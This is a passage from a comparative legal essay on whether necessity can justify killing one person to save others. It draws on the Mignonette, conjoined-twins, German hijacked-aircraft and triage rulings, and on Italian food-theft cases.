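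Many German scholars would still not punish the switchman. They accept an unwritten excuse for a person who sacrifices a few people to save many others, even strangers. This excuse depends partly on his having saved more people than he killed, so numbers matter again at this later stage. The act remains unlawful, so a worker who saw what was happening could use force to stop him.

### Excusing the killer in Ukraine

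Shvets reaches a similar conclusion from the Ukrainian code. She asks what punishing a person who killed to stay alive could achieve. Under Article 50, punishment serves to correct offenders and prevent new crimes as well as to exact retribution. Shvets doubts that a convicted survivor would choose to die in the same situation again. She cites the Russian jurist Tagantsev, who followed Kant on this point. Khmelevskaya quotes another of his remarks, that law and morality cannot demand heroism from ordinary people.

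Shvets concludes that a person should not be liable for killing one other person to save himself, or to save two or more people, if all of them were in danger and would inevitably have died otherwise. She relies on the part of Article 39 that exempts people who were too agitated to weigh the harms.

Her solution works for the man on the plank but fits other cases less well. The exemption depends on the person's actual state of mind, so it would not protect someone who had several minutes to think and stayed calm. The deterrence argument also covers only people who fear for their own lives, or perhaps their children's. The threat of prison can deter a switchman who stands safely beside the track. Finally, the exemption is for people who have exceeded the limits of necessity, so the man on the plank doesn't need it if equal harm is within those limits, as the text provides.

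According to Zaoralová, French lawyers disagree about a similar question. Some would treat killing someone to save one's own life as a result of "moral duress", which resembles an excuse. Others hold that the necessity defence itself covers interests of equal value.

### Preponderant interest and solidarity

Many of these positions draw on the two theories of necessity that Stojanović discusses, preponderant interest (the law should save whatever is worth more) and solidarity (people owe one another some sacrifice). The hiker may break into the cabin under either theory, because her life is worth more than the furniture and the owner can reasonably be asked to give it up.

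The two theories lead to different answers in the switchman's case. On the first, his choice depends on how much is lost on each track, and if lives can be added together, he should divert the train. On the second, he has to consider what anyone could demand of the track workers, and it is hard to see how they could owe the passengers their lives, however many passengers there are.

Stojanović criticizes both theories. He argues that the theory of preponderant interest allows an individual's legal position to be sacrificed too readily. Solidarity, in his view, is a vague idea whose limits have changed throughout history, and it may be a moral duty rather than a legal one. Neither theory can explain Serbia's rule on equal harm, since the rescued interest is not greater than the sacrificed one and nobody can be expected to make a sacrifice that brings no gain. Older Yugoslav lawyers saw no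 problem with this rule because they thought society had no reason to forbid someone from sacrificing one interest to save another of equal value. Stojanović replies that the rule gives legal force to the right of the stronger, and he calls the result completely unacceptable when one life is sacrificed to save another.

Stojanović proposes combining the theories of preponderant interest and solidarity in a principle of limited solidarity. A person may be required to give up something of lesser value to save something of greater value, but never something of equal value and never his life, even if his death would save several people. Anyone who culpably caused the danger has no claim to solidarity. In effect, preponderant interest sets the minimum condition, that the interest saved must outweigh the one sacrificed (A > C), and solidarity limits what the victim can lose.

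The combination explains why the hiker may burn the furniture but the switchman may not kill the workers, which neither theory does as well alone. It also fits Serbian civil law, under which the owner can claim compensation up to the value of what was saved. Its weak point is the limit it sets on solidarity, because someone who thinks that numbers matter will ask why the demands stop just short of death. Stojanović's account of professional duties offers some support for this limit. Police officers, firefighters, pilots and miners must accept danger as part of their work, but lawyers agree that even they need not do so when they are certain to die, and it would be strange to require more of a passer-by.

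Stojanović leaves open whether people accept this solidarity voluntarily or have it imposed on them by law. They might accept it out of altruism, or because they expect the same help if they are ever in danger. The answer affects the upper limit of this solidarity, because people might voluntarily agree to more than a legislature could fairly impose.

Khmelevskaya approaches the problem as a philosopher and doubts that any theory can make the choice just. She compares utilitarian ethics, which would save the largest number of people and perhaps those most useful to others, with egalitarian ethics, which would give extra help to the worst off. She thinks both call for choosing the lesser of two evils and differ only in how they define evil. Either choice is unjust by the standard of a moral ideal, because someone always loses a life of absolute value. This explains why the person choosing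 often feels guilty even after making the best possible choice.

Khmelevskaya's view is compatible with excusing the switchman, but it does not help much in deciding whether his act was justified, since a court has to classify the act even if every available act was unjust. Many of her examples come from the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors had to decide which patients to treat first. A doctor who gives the last ventilator to one of two new patients fails to save the other but does not kill him. Lawyers who think the difference between killing and failing to rescue matters could accept her reasoning about doctors and reject it for the switchman.

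Hegel defended necessity by arguing that a person in mortal danger must be allowed to act against another's rights, because forbidding this would deny him all his freedom. Stojanović notes that Hegel meant violating property rights to save a life. Khmelevskaya identifies a gap in the argument, which overlooks cases where the other person's life is also at stake and that person could make the same claim.

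### A victim who would have died anyway

The theories also lead to different conclusions if the facts change. In one of Foot's examples, which Zaoralová discusses, a cave is flooding and a man is stuck in the only exit. The people behind him can escape only by killing him with dynamite. If they leave him there, they will drown, and so will he unless his head is outside the cave.

When the man is certain to drown, the dynamite shortens his life by a few minutes. A lawyer who follows preponderant interest could count only those minutes as the harm caused. The killing would then be lawful even under the Russian rule, and even if it saved just one other person. If a lawyer instead counted the death in full, killing him to save one person would be unlawful under that rule, because the harms would be equal.

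Solidarity also becomes less demanding, since the stuck man will soon lose his life anyway. Even so, many German lawyers refuse to give a life less weight because little of it is left. They fear that the same reasoning would apply to a patient with a week to live, and then to one with a year. Someone who accepts the reasoning could reply that the patient's illness endangers no one else, while the stuck man is blocking other people and would die with them. But that reply justifies killing him partly by the danger he poses to others, and not only by how little time he has left.

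Shvets's requirement that death be inevitable is also hard to apply in practice. Nobody in the cave can be sure the water will keep rising, a frightened person is likely to judge this badly, and after the explosion nobody can check whether death was inevitable.

In the plank case, by contrast, either man could have survived, so the victim was not certain to die until the other man pushed him off. Killing him took away a real chance of survival, which the man whose head is inside the cave did not have, yet Shvets would treat the two victims in the same way.

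### An uninvolved victim

Suppose the pilot of a burning aircraft is about to crash into a crowded district and steers towards a sparsely populated one. If he kills someone there, that person was uninvolved and had been as safe as the workers on the siding. The German arguments about safe positions and equal lives seem to imply that the pilot acted unlawfully. Yet many people who would be unsure about the switchman's case would probably want the pilot to turn.

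One possible explanation is that the pilot does not know whom he will kill. If the aircraft is going to hit one of two hundred houses and nobody can tell which, each household faces a risk of 0.5 per cent. It is easier to justify requiring people to accept a small risk out of solidarity than a certain death, especially if they might just as well have been in the crowded district on the day of the accident. If the pilot can see a single farmhouse in his path, the whole risk falls on the people inside, and the case looks much more like the switchman's. For someone who only counts deaths, this makes no difference as long as the expected number is the same.

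Another explanation is that the pilot is already flying the aircraft. If he holds his course, he will fly it into the crowded district, so it is less clear that he would merely be failing to rescue the people there. The switchman, by contrast, controls neither train and could leave the points alone. This distinction would help the driver whose brakes have failed, but the people in the farmhouse would still be uninvolved.

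The pilot's reason for turning may matter too. Stojanović includes pilots among the people whose jobs require them to face danger, so a pilot who turned towards the houses only to improve his own chances would have a weaker case than one who turned to spare the crowd.

Zaoralová varies the cave example in a similar way. The trapped people can save themselves only by blowing up another part of the cave, which will kill the rescue workers clearing the main entrance. She thinks the case is more complicated when the person to be sacrificed was not already part of the situation. On the solidarity theory, these victims have an especially strong complaint because they came to help.

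She also criticises Czech law for comparing the results of an act without regulating the means, and mentions the doctrine of double effect as part of a possible solution. Under this doctrine, a person may cause harm as a side effect of doing good but may not intend it as a means. The pilot and the switchman would pass this test, because their plans would still work if the houses and the siding were empty, but the man who needs a stranger's liver would not. Supporters of counting could use the doctrine to answer Stetsiuk's warning about medicine, but they would have to add it to the codes.

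### A victim who caused the danger

Suppose the man stuck in the cave had ignored the guide's warning that the exit was too narrow for him. He is not attacking anyone, so the others cannot rely on self-defence. German lawyers use "defensive necessity" for averting a danger by harming the person it comes from, and "aggressive necessity" for averting it by harming someone else.

In its simple form, the principle of preponderant interest does not consider whether someone carelessly caused the danger, because carelessness does not make a person's life worth less. Baulin expressly allows harm both to people who caused the danger, for instance through carelessness, and to uninvolved people, but he does not suggest a different measure of harm for the two groups. Stojanović would require a rescuer who has to choose between them to sacrifice the interests of the person who caused the danger.

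That rule is persuasive for choosing between two possible victims, but it does not follow that the stuck man's mistake is enough to justify killing him when there is no other possible victim. He may have lost any claim to sacrifices from others, but that does not mean he owes them his life, and death is a very severe penalty for carelessness. Justifying the killing would require the further principle that whoever creates a danger must bear all the harm it causes. That principle is more convincing if he blocked the exit on purpose, although the case would then be close to self-defence.

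A similar difficulty arises when the person who caused the danger claims the defence. Serbian law denies it to him even if the harm averted was much greater than the harm caused. Stojanović points out that preponderant interest cannot explain this, because the greater interest remains greater whoever caused the danger. Some lawyers would consider fault when comparing the interests, but then they are no longer comparing only what each person stands to lose.

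### Values, wording and authority

Scholars can agree on the result without agreeing on how to rank the interests, and vice versa. Baulin and Lisova agree about what Article 39 permits but disagree about whether it should permit this. Lisova and Kuchuk agree that killing one person to save another is wrong, but Kuchuk thinks the law, properly interpreted, already forbids it. Shvets praises Lisova's proposal and sees a conflict with the constitution, yet she would let the killer go free because she thinks punishment would be pointless.

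Scholars also disagree about whether the state, as well as individuals, may rely on necessity. Stojanović thinks the defence exists because the state cannot always be present to protect people, so it lets them protect themselves under certain conditions. He would not let the state use it to sacrifice citizens' interests for its constitutional order or security. The German scholar Roxin would allow public authorities to rely on necessity in rare and extreme cases.

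A person could believe that shooting down a hijacked plane would be the lesser evil and still not want a minister to have the power to order it. Zaoralová thinks that Czech necessity law would justify shooting down a plane to save a larger number of people on the ground, but finds it unclear whether the state and its agents can use the defence or only private individuals can. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a statute that authorised orders to shoot down hijacked planes.

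Khmelevskaya, by contrast, thinks it is wrong to leave doctors and rescuers to choose again and again who will live, and to hold them legally responsible for each choice. She would prefer to rely on professional codes, special commissions and official documents that set the order of treatment. She accepts that the rules will sometimes place two patients in the same group, and that the doctor will then have to fall back on personal moral principles.

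## Court rulings on killing to save life

Scholars can adjust the invented cases of the plank and the switchman until an argument works, but judges must decide on the actual facts. In the few cases where one person's survival depended on another's death, or where a law provided for such cases in advance, courts have mostly reached a decision without saying whose life took priority.

### The Mignonette

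In May 1884 the English yacht Mignonette set out for Sydney with four people on board: Tom Dudley, the captain; Edwin Stephens, his mate; Edmund Brooks, a crewman; and Richard Parker, the seventeen-year-old ship's boy. On 5 July a wave sank the yacht 1,600 miles off the Cape of Good Hope. According to the summary *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens (1884)* (2021), the crew took to an open dinghy and lived for the first ten days on two tins of turnips, a turtle and a little rainwater. On the twentieth day Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, and all three men ate him. The case note *Regina v Dudley and Stephens* records that Brooks had refused to take part in the killing. A German vessel brought the survivors to Falmouth, and on the day they landed they described what had happened.

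The jury returned a special verdict, which listed its findings and left a higher court to decide whether the killing was murder. It found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he was so weak that he would probably have died before them. It also found no greater necessity to kill him than to kill any of the others.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), five judges of the Queen's Bench Division held unanimously that killing an innocent person to save one's own life was murder. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Coleridge, reviewed the old authorities and found that nearly all of them meant self-defence when they wrote about killing from necessity. One of them, Hale, held that even a starving man who takes food is a thief. Francis Bacon was the exception. He thought that a drowning man could justifiably push another off a plank. Coleridge replied that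 Bacon had cited no authority, and that nobody could lawfully kill an innocent neighbour to save himself.

He then argued that there is no absolute necessity to stay alive, because people sometimes have a duty to die. He wrote that a captain has this duty to his crew, and the crew to their passengers. This is a good argument against Dudley, who was the captain. It is weaker against Stephens, and it would not explain why a passenger in the same dinghy should be guilty.

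Coleridge's main objection was that nobody could say how to compare the lives. "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" he asked, and mentioned strength and intellect as possible answers. He also objected that the principle would leave the decision to the person who stood to gain from it, and here the men had chosen the youngest and weakest. Both are strong objections to the way Dudley and Stephens picked their victim, but neither addresses the number of lives saved. Coleridge treated the case as one man killing another to save himself, and never discussed whether it mattered that three people had survived.

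Drawing lots would have met part of Coleridge's objection, since nobody would have ranked the lives or chosen who died. He knew of an American case in which a court had condemned sailors for throwing passengers overboard, partly because they should have drawn lots to decide who would die. He approved of the result but found the reason "somewhat strange", and did not explain why.

Coleridge also pointed out that a ship might have come the next day, making the killing unnecessary, or might never have come, making it useless. But requiring certainty about the future would leave hardly anyone with a necessity defence. The hiker in the cabin, for example, doesn't know when the blizzard will end. The jury found that the men would probably have died, and people in a lifeboat could hardly have known more than that.

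Grove, one of the other judges, sent Coleridge a further objection too late for the judgment. If the men could justifiably kill Parker, then without a rescue two of the three survivors could kill the third, and the stronger of the last two could kill the weaker, so three people might die to give the fourth a chance of surviving. A court that counted lives under the Model Penal Code would allow the first killing, which saves three people, and the second, which saves two, but not the third, where the harms are equal. A literal reading of Ukraine's Article 39 would allow all three, so Grove's objection is much more damaging to a code that permits equal harm.

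The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment. Coleridge had admitted that judges often have to set standards they could not meet themselves, and thought that if the law was too severe they should leave mercy to the Sovereign. The outcome resembles the German excuse in section 35, since the killing remained a crime but the killers escaped most of the punishment. But a German court would have to explain why it excused them, and it might refuse to excuse Dudley because of his duties as captain. The six-month sentence shows that someone thought these men less blameworthy than other murderers, but because the Crown did not have to give reasons, it shows very little about how anyone compared the lives.

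### The conjoined twins

The next English case came to court before anyone had died. Twin girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary, were born in Manchester in 2000, joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she survived on blood that Jodie pumped through a shared artery. The doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could probably lead a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent because they could not accept killing one daughter to save the other. The hospital asked the court whether it could lawfully operate.

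The precedents were against allowing a defence for killing to save life. They included *R v Howe* (1987), as well as the Mignonette case. In *Howe*, the House of Lords held that a person who kills under threat of death has no defence to murder. Lord Hailsham reasoned that an innocent victim's life is at least as valuable as the killer's own, so the killer cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil. His argument covers only the choice between one life and another. Lord Mackay went further and doubted that the law should ever let anyone choose that one innocent person should die rather than another, which would also rule out killing one to save many.

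The trial judge avoided the problem by comparing the operation to the withdrawal of treatment. He reasoned that the surgeons would merely cut off Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may stop feeding a patient who will never recover. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins: Surgical Separation)* (2001), because cutting into a child's body and closing an artery is an act, and it would kill her. The three judges nevertheless agreed that the operation was lawful, for somewhat different reasons.

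Lord Justice Ward first weighed each girl's right to life and found the two equal. He then considered what the operation would do for each of them. Jodie would gain a normal lifespan and Mary would lose a few months of life, so the balance heavily favoured Jodie. He insisted that he was comparing the worth of the treatment to each girl, not the worth of their lives.

That distinction is hard to maintain. Doctors compare the benefits of treatment without ranking their patients, but they don't normally treat one patient by killing another. Once Ward had found the two rights equal, he could choose between the girls only by how long each could live and in what condition. If their prospects had been the same, his method would have given the surgeons no reason to prefer either. He also compared the parents to a family at the gates of a concentration camp who may take out one child and would choose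 the stronger. But the parents in that example do not kill the child they leave behind, and the twins' parents were troubled by the killing of one daughter to save the other.

Ward accepted that the surgeons would legally intend Mary's death because they knew it was virtually certain. He saw no way to apply the doctrine of double effect when the bad effect fell on a different patient. He reasoned that the surgeons owed Mary a duty not to operate and Jodie a duty to operate, and because they could not perform both, the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He added an argument close to self-defence. Mary was killing Jodie by draining her blood, though she was doing nothing unlawful. Ward compared her to a six-year-old boy who starts shooting in a playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but anyone may lawfully kill him to protect the other children.

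Lord Justice Brooke relied on the ordinary necessity defence. He took three requirements from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must do no more than is reasonably necessary, and the evil it inflicts must not be disproportionate to the evil it avoids. Brooke thought Coleridge's question of who should choose the victim did not arise, because Mary's condition had already marked her out for an early death. He noted that surgeons planning such an operation, unlike the men in the dinghy, would nearly always have time to ask a court first.

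Lord Justice Robert Walker thought that the operation was in Mary's interests too. He said it would give her "even in death, bodily integrity as a human being", and that she would die because her own body could not sustain her. Ward and Brooke disagreed, and it is difficult to see what a baby gains from a few minutes of bodily integrity. Walker's view is attractive because, if the operation benefits both girls, the court has no conflict of interests to resolve. It allowed him to conclude that he had not valued one life above another.

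The judges also limited the scope of their decision. Ward confined it to cases that meet three conditions: it is impossible to save X without bringing about Y's death, Y's continued existence will inevitably kill X within a short time, and X can live independently but Y never can, whatever doctors do. The track workers on Welzel's siding meet neither the second condition nor the third. Even the man stuck in the mouth of the cave probably fails the third, since he was healthy before he got stuck. Mary would have died soon anyway and was the source of the danger, two features that scholars usually discuss separately. Ward required both, so he avoided saying whether either alone would be enough.

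*The Greater Good*, a law article about the case, criticises the court for making the preservation of life the guiding principle of necessity. It argues for basing the defence on constitutional principles such as human rights and democracy, because judges who create such defences may be taking decisions that belong to parliament. Robert Walker acknowledged that unless parliament intervened, necessity would have to develop case by case. Surgeons separated the twins that November, and Mary died while Jodie survived.

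### The hijacked aircraft

In Germany the legislature did intervene, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law. An incident in January 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had alarmed the German authorities. An armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that the man was confused and acting alone. He landed once the authorities had met his demands, and did not resist arrest.

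The Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft as a last resort. According to the *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, they first had to try to warn and reroute it, and then to force it to land or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed them to attack it only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to destroy human lives and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order, and nobody ever did. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law because they flew often and might one day be aboard an aircraft that was shot down.

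The court declared the section void for two reasons, the first of which concerned powers. The constitution lets the armed forces help the German states with disasters and grave accidents, but the court held that they could not use military weapons for this. Its other objection about powers was that a single minister would usually take a decision that belonged to the whole government. In 2012 the court's two senates, sitting together, relaxed the ban on military weapons for emergencies of catastrophic proportions, but they did not change the second reason.

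That reason was the right to life together with human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless in the hijackers' hands. In the court's view, a state that shoots them down also treats them as mere objects, because it uses their deaths to save others. The court's summary, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), answers several counter-arguments. The court held that it is an unrealistic fiction to say that anyone who boards a plane consents to being shot down. It also held that calling the passengers part of the weapon meant no longer seeing them as human beings. It answered the argument that they were doomed anyway by saying that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live.

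This last answer conflicts with *Re A*, where all three judges relied on the fact that Mary would soon die. The cases differ in that Mary's body was killing her sister, while the passengers had only boarded a plane, and their deaths were less certain than hers. One of the planes hijacked on 11 September crashed before reaching a target, possibly because its passengers fought back, and the Frankfurt incident shows how easily the authorities could misjudge a hijacker's intentions. The German court mentioned only as an additional point that a minister would seldom have a complete picture. Its objection would remain even if everyone knew that the plane was about to hit a full stadium.

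The two courts also disagree about what happens when duties conflict. The German state has a duty to protect the people in the stadium and a duty not to kill the passengers. Ward would have let the doctors choose the lesser evil. The German court held that the state may protect people only by constitutional means, so the prohibition on killing comes first, leaving the state no choice. Suppose the plane carries a hundred passengers, would kill a thousand people on the ground, and can be stopped only by shooting it down. If the state obeys the ruling, eleven hundred people die instead of a hundred. The ruling ranks the two duties without comparing the lives, so it does not treat a passenger as worth more than a spectator. It will appeal to anyone who thinks, like Stojanović, that solidarity never requires a person to die for others.

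The prohibition protects only innocent people. The court did not object in principle to shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers, since they caused the danger and could end it at any time by giving up their plan. The section was void even for such planes, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. The judges could therefore have decided the case on that ground alone, but they chose to rule on dignity as well.

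The legal scholar Lepsius describes the issue as whether security may override the life of individuals, and sums up the court's answer as "definitely not". That summarizes the result fairly, but the court left two questions open. It did not decide whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves in defense against an attack that threatened to destroy the state, since the section was not about such attacks. It also did not decide whether a pilot who shot the plane down anyway would be guilty of a crime. A German criminal court might still grant him the unwritten excuse that many scholars would give the switchman.

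Russia adopted the opposite rule less than three weeks later. Under Article 7 of its law on countering terrorism, signed on 6 March 2006, the armed forces are to destroy an aircraft that ignores orders to land if there is a real danger of deaths or an environmental disaster. The same applies to an aircraft known to be hijacked when every attempt to make it land has failed. The article contains no exception for planes carrying passengers.

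This rule may rest on the assumption that the passengers will die anyway, so shooting down the plane shortens their lives by only minutes. It may instead rest on the assumption that the danger on the ground can outweigh their lives, but this fits the wording badly because the article does not require anyone to compare the numbers. Read literally, it would apply to a plane with three hundred passengers that threatened a handful of people, or only a river. Under Article 39 of the Russian criminal code, by contrast, causing harm equal to or greater than the harm averted exceeds the limits of necessity. The armed forces therefore have a wider power to sacrifice passengers than necessity gives a private person. The German ruling rests on the opposite assumption, that the passengers keep their full claim against the state until impact.

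### Who gets the ventilator

The difference between killing someone and failing to rescue them matters a great deal in hospitals. If two patients arrive together and only one ventilator is free, the doctor has a duty to treat both but can treat only one. German courts have recognised this kind of conflict of duties since 1890, on the old principle that no one can be obliged to do the impossible. Most German lawyers would not consider the doctor guilty of homicide, so a court would not need to decide whose life mattered more.

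Suppose an 83-year-old man is on the last ventilator when a 35-year-old father of two arrives with much better chances of survival. If the doctor disconnects the older man, she appears to kill him. Section 34 does not justify this, because one life does not substantially outweigh another. Section 35 excuses her only if the younger man is a relative or someone close to her. The unwritten excuse for people like the switchman does not apply either, because she saves only one person.

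Some lawyers try to avoid this result by describing the disconnection as an omission. They argue that switching off a ventilator is much like stopping mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, where the doctor merely stops helping. An engineer could even design a ventilator that stopped unless someone pressed a button every hour. But this example can also be used against their argument, because it would be odd for the machine's design to determine whether the doctor had committed homicide.

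Others point out that the older man already has his place and his family have stopped looking for another hospital, much like a passenger who has found a seat in a lifeboat. This argument doesn't depend on the difference between acts and omissions, but it gives great weight to who happened to arrive first. Under British guidance, there is no ethical difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it, and under Swiss guidelines, doctors should review every 48 hours whether to continue. Ward accepted that a duty not to kill could conflict with a duty to rescue, but even his reasoning would not clearly help a doctor who disconnected the older man, because Ward's conditions exclude a victim who might recover.

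The Federal Constitutional Court has twice considered how scarce ventilators are allocated. In the first case, disabled people feared that doctors in an overcrowded hospital would put them last. The court held in December 2021 that the constitution forbids disadvantaging them because of their disability and that parliament had to protect them. CBP, a Caritas association for disability services and psychiatry, recalls in *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2024) ("Statement to the Federal Constitutional Court") that the court told parliament to act without delay. The court left the choice of suitable rules to parliament.

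Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not disability, frailty or age as such. It also barred them from taking a ventilator from a patient already using it. This ban settled the dispute about disconnection in favour of whoever came first, at least for pandemics. The law was less successful at excluding the forbidden criteria, because age and frailty often reduce a patient's short-term chance of survival.

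Fourteen doctors and their union, the Marburger Bund, then challenged the section because it restricted their freedom to practise and to choose treatments. On 23 September 2025 the court declared it void, by six votes to two according to the trade article *Verfassungsgericht erklärt § 5c IfSG für nichtig* ("Constitutional Court declares section 5c void").

Accounts of this second decision can seem contradictory. The official formula in the federal law gazette, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) ("Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court"), mentions only the article on occupational freedom. The Library of Congress likewise reports in *Germany* (2025) that the section violated the freedom of health workers. But Germany's federal and state commissioners for disabled people write in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) ("The Constitutional Court's triage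 decision") that the court ruled on formal grounds and did not consider the substance.

Both descriptions are correct, because a law that restricts how doctors work needs a valid legal basis, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, federal powers cover fighting a pandemic, but the court regarded allocating ventilators as coping with its consequences, which is a matter for the individual states. The law firm Heuking (2025) adds in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* that a legislature may in principle restrict doctors' freedom in this way.

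The court decided only the question of powers, so it did not hold that doctors have a right to choose whom to save, or that they may disconnect one patient for another. In the aircraft case it could also have stopped at that question, but it went on to the merits. The 2021 ruling on disability still stands, and so does the ordinary law of homicide. A doctor who switched off the older man's ventilator today would no longer break section 5c, but a prosecutor could still charge her with killing him. In December 2025 Berlin's city government was asked in parliament which guidelines applied there in the meantime. The question and the government's answer were published in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025) ("Triage rules of the Infection Protection Act declared unconstitutional").

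### Why there are so few rulings

In both German triage cases the court reviewed rules, or the lack of them, not the death of a particular patient. Trials of people who have killed to save lives are very rare. Lord Coleridge could find no English precedent in 1884. Apart from the American case, he had only a story about seven English sailors and a judge on St Kitts in about 1641, from a medical treatise printed in Amsterdam.

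Many cases of killing to save life never lead to a reasoned judgment. In *Re A*, Robert Walker could find only one earlier court decision on separating conjoined twins, from Philadelphia in 1977. The panel deliberated for a few minutes and probably gave no reasons. Before a similar operation in Philadelphia ten years later, the hospital obtained clearance from the district attorney and approval from its own ethics committee, and did not go to court. If the prosecutor agrees beforehand, nobody has to write down why one child may die for the other. The Mignonette case reached a court because the survivors told people what they had done, and others in their position may well have kept quiet.

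The largest group of cases came before German courts after the Second World War. Doctors on trial for helping the Nazis murder psychiatric patients claimed that they had handed over a few patients to save the rest. Many of these claims were lies. Where a court could not rule out a real conflict, it sometimes exempted the doctor from punishment on a personal ground, though the killing remained unlawful. The courts did this only between 1945 and 1949, and the Federal Court of Justice has never followed them. These are the real cases closest to the switchman's, but they are poor evidence of how judges rank lives in an accident, because the danger came from a murderous state and the doctors worked within its system.

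No reported Ukrainian or Russian judgment appears to address whether Article 39 of either code allows killing one person to save another. Vaduev's case in Russia never reached that question. A Ukrainian lawyer defending the driver who killed one pedestrian to save himself could rely on the wording of the article and on Baulin, but not on precedent.

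## Court rulings on property, hunger, dignity and climate

Necessity also comes up in cases where nobody dies, such as food theft, the occupation of buildings and climate protests. Judges disagree about these cases too, and appeal courts have reversed several of the best-known rulings.

A court that rejects the necessity defence in these cases usually holds either that the interest the defendant tried to save did not rank high enough or that he could have saved it lawfully. The second reason lets the court avoid ranking the interests. If a hungry man could have eaten at a soup kitchen, his theft is a crime whether or not hunger outranks property. An acquittal based on necessity usually shows more about the ranking, because the court must find that every requirement was met, including the comparison of interests.

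### Hunger against a shop's property

In 2011 Roman Ostriakov, a homeless man from Ukraine, paid for some breadsticks at a supermarket in Genoa and tried to leave with two pieces of cheese and a packet of sausages, together worth €4.07, in his pocket. Another customer had told the store's security, according to the news report *Italian court rules food theft 'not a crime' if hungry*. A court sentenced him to six months in prison and a fine. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reports that the Genoa appeal court upheld the sentence but suspended the prison term. The prosecutor then appealed, but only because he thought the offence was attempted theft, since Ostriakov had not yet left the premises (TradeArabia, *Stealing food ‘not a crime if you need it’*, 2016).

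In 2016 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, overturned the conviction, going further than the prosecutor had asked. It held that Ostriakov took the food "in the face of the immediate and essential need for nourishment", as translated in the ABA Journal's *Hungry man who stole cheese and hot dogs*.

The court put a hungry man's need to eat above four euros' worth of a supermarket's property. It relied partly on the small amount, so the ruling doesn't establish how much more he could have taken. Part of the ranking was already in the Italian penal code, whose necessity article covers only a danger of serious harm to a person. A man who steals to save his furniture cannot use it, however valuable the furniture is.

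This restriction helped defeat the defence of a woman from Apulia who had illegally connected her home to the electricity grid. She said she had been evicted, had no job and had a daughter to support. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the Court of Cassation upheld her conviction because electricity provides comfort and opportunities but is not indispensable to life. The court also thought she had lawful ways out of her situation. In giving the first reason, the court ranked interests as well as assessing danger, because it treated a home without power as uncomfortable rather than dangerous and so put her interest in a class that the defence does not protect.

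The same court refused the defence to a homeless woman who had taken €82 worth of Parmesan from a Turin supermarket in 2014. According to Blitz Quotidiano, she had removed the anti-theft devices and meant to sell the cheese, so the court could have distinguished her from Ostriakov on those facts alone. But it also said she could have gone to Caritas, a Catholic charity. If the existence of a charity defeats the defence, it is hard to see why Ostriakov went free, since Genoa presumably had charities too.

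Lower courts have been stricter still. A Genoa judge sentenced an eighty-year-old widow to two months and twenty days in prison for stealing €20 worth of bread, meat, biscuits and limoncello. Her lawyer pleaded necessity because she was plainly destitute, though the limoncello cannot have helped that plea. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the judge thought the theft deserved punishment even though she had stolen to eat. That is close to Hale's view that a starving man who takes food is a thief, and hard to reconcile with the later ruling on Ostriakov.

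The Conversation's *Is it really criminal to steal food when you’re destitute* contrasts Ostriakov with Louisa Sewell, whom English magistrates fined £328.75 for stealing a four-pack of Mars bars. The authorities had stopped her benefits and she had not eaten for days. Her solicitor may have mentioned her hunger only to reduce the sentence, in which case the magistrates never had to decide whether it took priority over the shop's property.

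### Shelter and the welfare state

Feinberg's hiker is allowed to occupy a stranger's cabin for three days and burn the furniture. A homeless mother who moves into an empty flat with her child in winter may face as much danger and do less damage. Yet criminal courts in continental Europe generally refuse her the necessity defence because there is a public housing system. They also refuse it to people who smuggle drugs to escape extreme poverty.

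Many criminal-law scholars support these refusals with an argument about democracy. When states did little for the poor, people in need had to rely on the solidarity of others. Today parliaments decide how much to spend on housing, medicine and foreign aid, and officials distribute the money. A person who takes what she needs from a stranger replaces parliament's decision with her own, and a judge who acquits her approves of this. On the strictest version of this view, nobody may claim necessity where the law has already settled the conflict or set up a procedure for it, even to save a far greater interest. A father could not claim necessity for stealing a medicine that public insurance excludes because of its price, since the authorities had already considered patients like his son when they decided which medicines to cover.

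The argument explains why courts pay more attention to whether there was another lawful route than to which harm was greater. Forging a medical certificate to get an organ sooner is also unfair, because it takes the organ from someone who may be just as ill. Ulfrid Neumann, a German legal scholar, objects more generally to using necessity to redistribute property.

A more moderate view accepts that democratic decisions come first but holds that parliament has decided only about the dangers it considered. If a new medicine is missing from the list only because it came out last month, a father who steals it does not defy anyone's decision. Similarly, a parliament that declines to pay for a rescue team on every mountain has not decided that hikers should freeze outside locked cabins.

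Under the moderate view, it also matters whether the procedure works. Suppose a homeless woman has a legal right to housing but has slept on the street for months because the housing office has no money. If she moves into an empty flat, she gets what the legislature promised her. The same reasoning would cover someone who cannot get housing because he refuses to bribe an official, if complaining to the police would be useless. It would not cover a patient on a properly run organ waiting list, even if he is dying. If the act remains unlawful, a court could still excuse it, because a state that failed to house someone has little standing to punish her for finding shelter.

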